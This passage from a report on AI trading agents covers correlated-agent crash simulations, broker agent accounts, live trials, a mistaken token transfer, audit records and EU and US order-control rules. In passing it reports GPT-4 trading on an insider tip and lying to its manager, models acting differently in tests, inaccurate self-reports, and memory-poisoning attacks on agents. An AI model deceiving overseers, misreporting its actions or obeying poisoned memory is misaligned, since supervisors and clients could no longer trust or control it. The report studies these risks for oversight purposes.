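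The assumption that agents are identical matters most for timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of headline runs, and 600 did so in 97 per cent. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Such differences raise the number of agents needed for a crash, but the same mechanism can still cause one if enough agents hold the same share and read the same report, as the simulation assumes they do.

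Giving the agents different personalities had mixed results. One added sentence told each agent what kind of investor its owner was, such as a long-term saver or a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones. Crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents became rare because some agents now kept their shares after the headline. But Luna, which had never sold because of price alone, now did so when acting for a momentum trader. With 400 Luna agents, the sell program led to a crash in every run.

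The third weakness is that each situation rests on only nine answers. To measure the resulting uncertainty, Wang and Saxena drew nine answers at random from the original nine, with repeats allowed, and reran the market with 30 such sets. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall in the outside crash ranged only from 15.8 to 18.1 per cent. Results for the sell program varied much more. Depending on the draw, it led to a crash in 40 to 100 per cent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, and in 0 to 100 per cent with 800 Gemini agents. The evidence that Gemini agents can turn a modest sale into a crash is therefore weak.

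This method also misses some of the uncertainty. If all nine answers are "hold", every redraw is "hold" too, but a model that sells a fifth of the time would still give nine "hold" answers in a row about 13 per cent of the time. This matters little for Luna, which held in all 162 cases without a headline. It matters more for individual situations in which DeepSeek's behaviour changes quickly, such as the first large fall. The snapshots also stop at a five-minute fall of 6 per cent and a loss of 3 per cent, so the models' behaviour in the deepest part of a 17 per cent crash is an assumption.

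A live test addressed part of this problem by using Luna, rather than recorded answers, for each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline. The more than 10,000 separate calls used prices that reflected earlier sales. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, just as it had with the recorded answers. This is reassuring about the headline result, but it does not test the deepening of the outside crash, which depends on DeepSeek's reaction to falling prices. A similar live test with DeepSeek would be the most useful next experiment.

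### Do different models make different mistakes?

Mixing the three models reduced the damage in the outside crash, mostly because a third of the agents then followed Luna and kept their holdings. A market with many different models might be safe if their mistakes cancelled out.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how far mistakes cancel. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained. They then compared what was left across models. If these leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average leftover of *N* models has variance

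(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half the variance.

More capable models had more similar leftovers, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Buying models from several companies may therefore help less than expected. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so are not independent, which makes the link between capability and similarity less certain than the statistics suggest.

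Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In a simulated market where the models received a fairly accurate estimate of the share's value, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The result reversed when every model also read commentary claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Pricing errors were then five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment measured instruction-following as well as judgement.

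### Shared advisers and shared risk rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, studies a slower crash, which unfolds over days instead of minutes. In the simulation, AI advisers built on a handful of language models manage portfolios of 20 large US shares for many clients. Each adviser forms a view of the shares and follows automatic risk rules. For half of the clients, the adviser reduces holdings when recent volatility rises above a target, and 30 per cent of clients have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15 per cent loss. The advisers' trades move prices, and the new prices feed back into the rules.

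Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the advisers' views amount to when there are very many clients:

1 ÷ [(1 − *h*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models, 0.48. *H* is the sum of the squares of the models' market shares, a measure of concentration, and is 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026. The result is about 2.0. It would be only 3.5 even if the market were split among countless equal models, which would bring *H* close to zero.

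In the simulation, views this similar mostly did not cause market-wide selling, because an adviser with a negative view of one share usually moves the money into another. Similar views therefore crowd clients into the same shares without lowering the whole market. The risk rules do lower it, because they require many clients to reduce all their shareholdings at once.

Kohli measured the worst five-day falls that the advisers caused and tested ways to reduce them:

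| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models instead of one dominant model | No clear effect |
| Views that depend more on the client | 6% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Both of those, plus a cap on the advisers' daily trading under stress | 63% smaller |

This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's result, where mixing models did help. The results probably differ because Wang and Saxena's agents have no separate risk rules. The language model decides whether to sell when prices fall, so replacing some DeepSeek agents with Luna also changes how the market reacts to a fall. In Kohli's simulation, advisers on different models still follow the same risk rules.

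Concentration did matter when only one model received a wrong signal. An error in the dominant model, used by 80 per cent of clients, lowered the market by about 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent for the same error in one of ten equally popular models. When the error reached every model, having more models made no difference.

An auditor could read Kohli's risk rules in the code, which isn't possible with a language model's reaction to a price. But the auditor could not tell from the code how many other clients have the same rules. A supervisor who collected the risk settings from every firm could see how closely they matched.

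Kohli's advisers are rules that stand in for language models, and Kohli takes the value of 0.48 for ρ from Ross and colleagues. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence that language models produce similar views. Kohli's result about risk rules is less affected, because it hardly depends on how similar the views are.

### Evidence from real funds and human comparisons

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* found, by contrast, that the returns of hedge funds that use AI move together less than those of other hedge funds. Its data go back to the early 2010s, so many of these funds must have used older methods that each firm trained for itself. The finding may be weak evidence about retail customers who all rent the same few language models.

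According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve found that language-model agents copied one another less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. In *Ex Machina* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues let language models choose whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. The models held different beliefs and coordinated poorly. Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default.

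These results are evidence that language-model traders don't always act alike. They are still consistent with the headline experiment, where the agents sold together because each reacted separately to the same report, without copying one another.

Calm periods may also be a poor guide to risk under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which several firms trained agents on similar data. The agents' positions matched about as closely in stressed markets as in calm ones, so a supervisor who watched only positions would have missed that the risk of the agents suffering large losses together rose from 39.2 to 79.3 per cent under stress.

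*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests treating simulations as a source of hypotheses, which is a fair way to read Wang and Saxena's crash rates. It also notes that nobody has studied the market impact of large numbers of trading agents. Standard measures of herding exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to live trading by agents. Brokers that host these agents could start by checking their own records to see how many accounts sell the same share within a few minutes of the same headline.

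## Language-model traders with live accounts

In May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker that mainly serves small investors, began letting customers connect an AI agent to a brokerage account and trade real money through it. An auditor can't read such an agent's decision rule in its code. The obvious alternative is to test the agent first, which works only if it behaves the same way in the live market.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

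According to Robinhood's launch statement (2026), a customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can use only the money in that account. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use outside software. The customer gets a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. This helps only if the customer is paying attention, and the company warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

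At launch, agents could trade only shares. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* limited them to "long" orders, so they could buy shares and sell those they held, but not sell short. An agent could look up prices and holdings, simulate an order to check for warnings, and place or cancel orders. If the customer had told it to act without approval, it could trade without any person seeing those warnings. The separate account is the stronger safeguard because it restricts the agent's access to money regardless of the model's output.

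In September, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, and most were probably price checks rather than orders. The company also introduced agents built into its app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. These agents ask for approval before each trade by default, but customers can turn that off.

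The accounts are still small. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's October earnings call, they together held more than $250 million. That is about 0.06 per cent of all customer assets at Robinhood and, if the number of accounts had not changed, roughly $1,700 per account.

Professional traders expect slower adoption in their own work, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view is compatible with rapid growth among small investors.

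Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the terms of five companies that offer trading agents and found that all leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. Few customers could audit an agent themselves, so many will probably rely on its past results.

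### Why a good trial may not predict live trading

Past results can mislead because the model's training data may cover the test period. Researchers often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns vary. *Profit Mirage*, a paper cited in the November 2026 survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found that the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the date when the model's training data ends.

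Markets also change, so memory may not explain the whole fall. But another paper in the survey, *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact index levels and returns from before their cutoff but none from after it. Telling the models not to use this knowledge did not help. When researchers hid a company's name and the date, the models could often work out both from small clues. In the simulated-market study, Gemini also seemed to recognise a famous hoax.

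The size of the look-ahead bias depends on the task. One team trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Its strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, so more than half of the apparent forecasting ability may have been real. A tester can avoid most of the bias by starting the test period after the model's training cutoff, though this leaves little data for testing a new model.

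The vendor may also update the model after the trial. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) requested the same DeepSeek and Claude models throughout a trial of little more than a week, but the replies carried several different model identifiers. This doesn't prove that the models' parameters changed, but it means a user can't be sure which model is answering. Knight Capital could have compared the files on its eight servers, but the customer of a hosted model usually has no files to compare. There is little evidence on how much ordinary updates change an agent's trades, because researchers have mostly studied deliberate attacks.

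Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The survey describes *Replayable Financial Agents*, an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50 to 96 per cent of the time. Some small models repeated theirs almost perfectly but were right only 20 to 42 per cent of the time. If each decision has an independent 96 per cent chance of matching, a series of 20 decisions will match in full only about 44 per cent of the time. In a live account, one different trade also changes the holdings on which the next decision depends.

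Errors can also persist in an agent's memory. A language model by itself retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software stores notes, beliefs and holdings and adds them to later prompts. The study *TradeTrap* tampered with these records. In one test the agent lost 61 per cent of its money, and in another it put almost everything into one position. False memories carried over into new sessions, and the usual risk controls did not catch the failures. Because the researchers introduced the errors on purpose, the results show how much damage false memories can do, but not how often they arise. A short trial that starts with an empty memory would probably miss the problem.

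### FIDES-Live: ten models on live prices

Tian and colleagues, who work for DGrid AI, avoided the training-data problem by running their agents on live prices. They gave each of ten models a paper account with $10,000 and simulated the trades with their own software. Five of the models came from US companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, the older GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4.20) and five from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3 235B).

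The main trial ran from 30 September to 7 October 2026 and covered six cryptocurrencies, with a decision roughly every 15 minutes. A smaller trial on 28 and 29 September used US shares and exchange-traded funds. The main trial had 7,299 rounds and the smaller one had 310, counting each model's account separately.

In each round, a model received market data and the state of its account. It wrote a rationale and a list of orders, which could be empty. It could also make promises about the account after trading, such as keeping at least 30 per cent in cash. In the cryptocurrency trial, a pre-trade check rejected the whole list if the orders would leave less than 20 per cent in cash or more than 30 per cent in one coin. The software then filled any accepted orders and gave the model a receipt. The model had to use the receipt to report its cash, total value, holdings and number of filled orders.

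The researchers compared these records afterwards:

| Mismatch | Cryptocurrency | Shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision not in the required form | 192 of 7,244 (2.7%) | 12 of 309 (3.9%) |
| Proposed order rejected | 117 of 338 (35%) | 105 of 168 (63%) |
| Promise about the account not kept | 173 of 3,065 (5.6%) | 6 of 202 (3.0%) |
| Cash or holdings inconsistent with filled orders | 0 of 7,299 | 0 of 310 |
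| Report inconsistent with the receipt, or unreadable | 668 of 7,265 (9.2%) | 35 of 309 (11.3%) |

(The totals leave out failed calls to a model and promises that the researchers could not check because prices were missing or out of date.)

The accounts always balanced, so the errors were in what the models wrote. DeepSeek and Claude produced 665 of the 668 faulty cryptocurrency reports. DeepSeek's decisions were in the correct form 99 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent of its reports were accurate. In one inaccurate report, DeepSeek gave the right cash and holdings and stated that no orders had gone through, but then put the number of filled orders at two. In another, it put the number at 1,584,655,368. Testing only DeepSeek's decisions would not have revealed how poor its reports were.

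More than half of the faulty reports were faulty only because the software could not read them. That causes problems for any program that depends on the reports, but it is not false accounting. Of the 105 rejected share orders, 100 failed because market prices were unavailable, not because the models made a mistake.

In the cryptocurrency trial, models broke 2 per cent of their promises when they proposed no orders and 37 per cent when they proposed some. But most of the broken promises in the second group came from rounds where the pre-trade check had rejected the orders, so the account never reached the promised state. When the orders went through, models kept 139 of 150 promises, or 93 per cent. The overall figure of 94 per cent is weak evidence about active trading, because 97 per cent of the valid decisions contained no orders.

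All ten models lost money over the one complete seven-day session, with losses of 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. Seven of them made no reporting errors in that time. A model can therefore keep accurate records and still lose money, though one week is much too short to judge trading skill.

The study did not check whether a model's rationale matched its orders. Its software also filled orders close to the quoted price without modelling how they would move the price. This omission hardly matters for a $10,000 account trading Bitcoin, but it means the results can't show what would happen if many such agents traded together.

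### Alpha Arena: six models with real money

Alpha Arena, a public contest described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, had six leading models trade cryptocurrency perpetuals with real money. These are futures contracts with no expiry date, and traders can borrow to take positions larger than their deposit. For each trade, the model gave the size, the amount of borrowing, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. Outsiders can verify the trades on a blockchain.

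Most of the models lost money over the short season, and their stated confidence poorly predicted their performance. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

The contest is better evidence than a paper account of whether agents can complete real trades, but it is weak evidence of which model trades best. If each of six traders had an even chance of making money, at least four would lose money by luck alone in about a third of such contests. Trading costs make losses more likely. The six accounts were also not independent, because the same swings in cryptocurrency prices affected all of them.

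Longer or repeated trials have also produced unstable rankings, so a customer has little reason to expect a model that ranked first once to do so again. In the NextFund project, the order of the models changed from quarter to quarter. The first version of another test, StockBench, reported that most models did worse than buying and holding shares, while the revised version reported that most did better. In a third test, GPT-4.1 earned the best return on shares but lost more than 30 per cent on prediction markets.

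### The mistaken token transfer

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. Finder puts the loss at about $250,000, the agent's own figure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000 and names Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, as the agent's builder.

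*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* is a detailed first-hand account by the agent's builder, pashpashpash. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to tools and stores its notes. Pash gave it a Twitter account, a wallet containing $50,000 and permission to trade. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave it 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money.

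The trouble began when the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but not before a crash. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. Reading them restored its habit of giving tokens away, but not its knowledge that it already owned about 52 million of them.

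A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, supposedly for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

On this account, the agent tried to send a small gift but had lost track of what was already in the wallet. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards would have given the right number. The OECD summary and Finder both suggest instead that the agent misunderstood the request.

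Another possible explanation, suggested by an X user and relayed by ChainCatcher, is that the agent misplaced the decimal point. ChainCatcher reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,283. A decimal error seems less likely if the agent sent every token it had, because the error would match the whole balance only by coincidence. The two amounts also share their first five digits, so someone may have derived the "intended" figure from the actual one afterwards.

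The size of the loss is uncertain because it depends on the price of a new, thinly traded token. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Selling all 52 million at once would have pushed the price down, so nobody could have sold them for $450,000 that day. Pash also writes that the publicity brought in trading fees, and that the wallet soon held more than $300,000.

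A code audit could have found that OpenClaw did not save the agent's notes before a crash. Pash was also running an old version, and believed that a newer one had fixed the bug behind the crash. An audit could hardly have predicted that strangers would give the agent a fortune in tokens or that it would start tipping people. Even without that prediction, a limit of $500 per transfer, enforced outside the model, would have blocked the mistake whatever the cause. Robinhood's first set of tools did not let agents send money or shares to a stranger, which rules out this particular accident, but an agent that was wrong about its holdings could still sell too much.

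### Reconstructing one decision

Pash could explain the transfer because the old conversations had survived and the blockchain had recorded the payment. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that any agent's records are good enough if a reviewer can use them to reconstruct a single decision without relying on the agent's own explanation.

The survey's minimum is time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. It also recommends recording what the agent read from memory and keeping confirmation from an outside source. For Lobstar Wilde, a full record would include these entries:

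| Record | Entry for the token transfer |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The request for 4 SOL, and the balance of 52 million read after the purchase |
| Memory | Old conversations that described the habit of tipping, without the earlier balance |
| Version and settings | The language model, its instructions and the old version of OpenClaw |
| Reasoning | The agent's stated reason for sending that amount |
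| Order and purpose | A gift of about $300, next to a transfer of 52 million tokens |
| Human intervention | Pash's restart, the instruction to catch up, and the lack of any approval for the transfer |
| Outside confirmation | The purchase and the transfer on the blockchain |

The entry linking each order to its purpose would have exposed the mistake immediately. Yet none of the surveyed studies records all five minimum items. Alpha Arena and NextFund come close by recording inputs, reasoning and the link between order and purpose.

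The agent's stated reason is the weakest entry because the same model generates it, with no guarantee that it matches what produced the decision. In the *Strategic Deception* experiment, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure to perform and received an illegal insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. Explanations can also be wrong without such pressure. When other researchers asked models which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks, the answers did not match the inputs that had changed the result.

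Even a guess about why a model acted can suggest what to check. The claim that Lobstar Wilde mistook its whole balance for a purchase is such a guess, and it suggests checking the order of the purchase, the balance check and the transfer, which the logs can establish.

A reviewer could test the guess by replaying the decision with and without the earlier balance in the prompt. One replay of each would prove little, because models often change their answers. If the agent sent everything in 80 of 100 replays without the balance and in none of 100 with it, the missing balance would be a convincing explanation. The replays would need the same model version, which is a good reason to record it, although the vendor may no longer offer it.

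Reviewers also need logs of the agent's memory to find the other decisions that an error affected. In a fictional example in the survey, an agent reads a false headline about Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. With a record of which beliefs each order used, the reviewer can trace both purchases to the headline and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. The broker's statement also shows that the agent owns 2,800 shares, not the 3,000 in its notes.

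*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* describes attacks that reversed many of the decisions made by teams of trading agents, but the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that reviewed only its losing trades would therefore miss many such attacks, so it would also have to review some of its profitable ones.

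## Order checks, live monitoring and the rules that require them

Records help a reviewer explain a decision after an agent has traded. Market law also requires controls that act earlier, and most of them examine a program's behaviour or its orders rather than its code. The main EU list of these controls is RTS 6, a set of technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It began as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) and is now numbered 2017/589. A UK version remains part of UK law, according to the FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6*.

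### From the first test to the yearly review

A firm's first duty under RTS 6 is to write down how it will develop and test a program. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch and every substantial update. The tests must ensure, among other things, that the program does nothing unintended and "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". The second requirement is hard to test on one program alone. Agent B in the order-book example, which sells 400 shares if the best bid falls below $9.95, causes disorder only if other traders do certain things first.

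The conformance test has a simpler purpose, which is to check that the program works properly with the exchange's systems. For agent B, it would show that the program reads the best bid correctly and that its order arrives as a sale of 400 shares. The firm repeats the test before each material update and whenever the exchange materially changes its systems.

Firms must test a program's behaviour away from their live systems and adapt the tests to the market where they will use the program. RTS 6 does not require other traders in the test to react to the program, so a backtest could apparently be enough.

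Real rivals can first respond to an agent during a limited release, which RTS 6 calls controlled deployment. Before launch, the firm sets limits on the number of securities and exchanges, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. Tight limits reduce losses from mistakes, but they also hide the price impact of larger orders. If agent A had sold 80 shares in a trial instead of 800, the best bid would have stayed at $10.00 and agent B would have done nothing.

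Every order must pass pre-trade checks, which block orders priced outside a set range or unusually large in value or volume, and limit how many messages a program can send to the exchange. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated person switches it back on. This control could have stopped Knight Capital's router in 2012. A firm may override a block only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

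While the program trades, the trader responsible for it and a separate risk team must both watch it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Alerts about possible market manipulation may come as late as the next trading day. The firm must also compare its own logs with the exchange's records, in real time if the exchange supplies them that way. This comparison should be especially useful for a language-model agent, whose notes about what it owns may be wrong.

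The kill switch must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders on every exchange. For this, the firm has to know which program, trader or client sent each order. It also has to be able to shut down a program without causing disorder, since cancelling a large trader's bids can leave a market short of buyers.

The firm reviews its programs and controls once a year. Risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it, senior management approves it, and the firm has to fix any deficiencies. The review includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. The test mostly measures capacity, so a system can pass it and still send the wrong orders.

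None of the testing rules requires anyone to read source code. The closest one requires someone chosen by senior management to review each material change before it goes live, in as much depth as the change warrants. The firm must also record when it changed its trading software, what it changed, and who made and approved the change.

### The US market access rule

Rule 15c3-5 applies to US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) mostly covers orders and hardly addresses how a firm builds the program that sends them.

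The broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is unreasonable or they seem to be duplicates. The size check can cover several orders sent over a short period, so it can catch a mistaken order even if it is split into smaller ones.

| Control | RTS 6 (EU) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) |
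|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Required | Not mentioned |
| Limited release | Required | Not mentioned |
| Limits on order price and size | Required | Required |
| Limits on total exposure | Required | Required for each customer and for the broker |
| Live monitoring | Alerts within five seconds | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Kill switch | Required | Not mentioned |
| Yearly review | Approved by senior management | Certified by the chief executive |

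The SEC says these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot have them switched off, even if the customer trusts an agent completely. The rule applies equally to orders from people, fixed rules and language models, so it did not need rewriting when brokers began to allow AI agents.

The weakness of an order check is that someone has to choose its limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2022 summary of findings by the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks and unreasonable daily limits for large customers. Other firms relied on an outside company's checks without understanding how they worked. An auditor might well find no fault in the code of a check with an unreasonable limit, because the fault would be in the number the firm had entered.

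### Retraining, small changes and outside suppliers

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, reviewed pre-trade checks with them in 2024, following the Nordic crash that Citigroup triggered in 2022. Most firms had such checks, but how they set and managed them varied and was "not always robust". ESMA responded to these findings with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In its February announcement, ESMA (2026) calls the briefing non-binding, so the briefing interprets RTS 6 without adding to it.

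RTS 6 requires new tests after a "material change" but does not define the term. ESMA defines it as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risk or compliance, such as new decision rules, new markets, a different data supplier or the retraining of a machine-learning component. Retraining can change how a program trades without changing its source code, so a reviewer who compared the old and new code could miss the change.

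ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a program sells 400 shares at a time, and its weekly recalibration raises that number by 1 per cent. No single week's change seems worth a test, but after a year the program sells 671. In the briefing, ESMA leaves firms to decide how to manage this risk. A firm could simply compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, instead of with last week's.

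A firm that buys or rents its program from an outside supplier remains fully responsible for it. The contract should give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the firm must be able to suspend the program without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, the supplier can promise to meet it, but the regulator will still hold the firm responsible.

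Several other points seem to respond to Citigroup's mistake. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not be able to avoid them by splitting an order. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft warning take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. When a program divides a large order into pieces, the firm should check the original order, each piece and the running total. Checking the running total would catch a program that keeps sending pieces after it has filled the order.

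If a language model chooses the price or quantity of an order, ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading, so the rules apply even if a trader approves the order. ESMA does not count a model that only suggests an investment, provided that a person decides the details and the execution is not algorithmic.

### Where language models fit poorly

Limits on orders work as well for language-model agents as for other programs, but the duties to test a program, record its changes and understand it are much harder to apply to these agents.

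Because a language model's answers vary, each test is only a sample. If an agent sends a bad order in 1 per cent of cases like the one tested, 100 independent trials will miss the problem about 37 per cent of the time. The tests may also be unrepresentative. In *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, Breeden (2026) mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

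Firms must record changes, but a firm that rents a model may not know about them, as the changing model identifiers in the live-price trial suggest. Even a firm that hosts its own model has to decide which changes count. A new sentence in the prompt probably does, since one sentence was enough to move prices in the collusion experiments. But an agent that keeps notes also changes its future behaviour whenever it writes one. ESMA's definition of a material change, taken literally, might cover every note, and no firm could retest its agent that often.

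RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's programs work. ESMA concludes that the programs should be explainable and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A firm can describe the prompt, tools and limits of a language-model agent, but the agent's explanation of a particular trade may not give the real reason for it.

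The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little for now. According to ESMA, trading algorithms that use AI are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, which need a strict assessment before sale. The list comes up for review every year.

US bank regulators have left these agents out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, test and monitor their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers neural networks that only forecast prices, which are easier to test.

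The exclusion of generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 has limited effect. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that these types of AI still fall under banks' general duty to manage risk, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. Brokers' duties under Rule 15c3-5 also stay the same.

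Still, it seems a missed opportunity, because much of the guidance would suit a language-model agent. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, to keep monitoring it after launch, and to learn the limits of an outside supplier's model even if the supplier withholds the code. By contrast, Breeden (2026) writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply to any technology and deliberately include points relevant to AI.

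### Two language models behind order checks

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pre-trade checks and surveillance alerts work on language-model agents. It ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated order book, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and then decided what to send. In half of the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) as cheaply as possible. In the rest, it was a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Half of the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

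Every session had a limit on the agent's position. Some sessions added checks that rejected very large orders, orders at too many different prices, and orders that would trade with the agent's own. Others also capped the total quantity the agent could have on offer.

The surveillance alerts covered several suspicious patterns, but the models triggered only the one for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself. Suppose a market maker has offered to sell at $10.02. The price rises, and the market maker sends a new bid at $10.03 before cancelling the old offer, so it buys from itself. The shares don't change owner, but other traders see what looks like a real sale.

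All the self-matches happened in the market-making sessions:

| Model and prompt | Self-matches without checks | Self-matches with all checks | Lots traded without checks | Lots traded with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
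| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

(The lots are averages per session, counting whichever was smaller, the number bought or the number sold.)

The checks eliminated self-matches, but they also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15 per cent. Most of that reduction probably came from the limit on the number of different prices, which is unrelated to self-matches and accounted for 63 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders. Only 16 of the rejected orders would have traded with Sonnet's own orders. A firm worried only about self-matches might have avoided much of the reduction by using the self-match check alone, though the study did not test this.

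The reminder helped Sonnet, which had far fewer self-matches and no clear loss of trading. Haiku already rarely traded with itself. With the reminder, its conduct did not measurably improve, and it completed about a fifth less trading. The software could not read at least one of Haiku's replies in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. The comparisons exclude these sessions, so the reminder may have harmed Haiku's performance more than they show. An instruction that improves one model can evidently make another worse, so a firm that switches models should test its prompt again.

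Neither model triggered an alert when its task was to buy, but Haiku bought only about 60 per cent of what it was supposed to. The cap on total quantity reduced that share by another 5 percentage points. A firm that looked only at alerts would have missed the shortfall.

### What an absence of alerts means

If a check rejects every order that would cause a self-match, the self-match alert can never go off. The lack of alerts then shows that the check works, but it isn't evidence of how the agent behaves. The same is true of any alert whose threshold is higher than the limit in a check. For example, if a check stops an agent from offering more than twice the quantity normally available at the best price, an alert set at three times the normal quantity can never go off.

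Rejected orders are more informative. Sonnet's 16 rejected self-matches show that it kept repeating a mistake that the checks had made harmless. ESMA advises firms to count how often each pre-trade check triggers so that they can judge the checks, but the counts would also help them judge an agent.

An agent that triggers no alerts may still be behaving badly, because alerts cover only patterns that someone has thought to describe or has found in past examples.

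### False alarms

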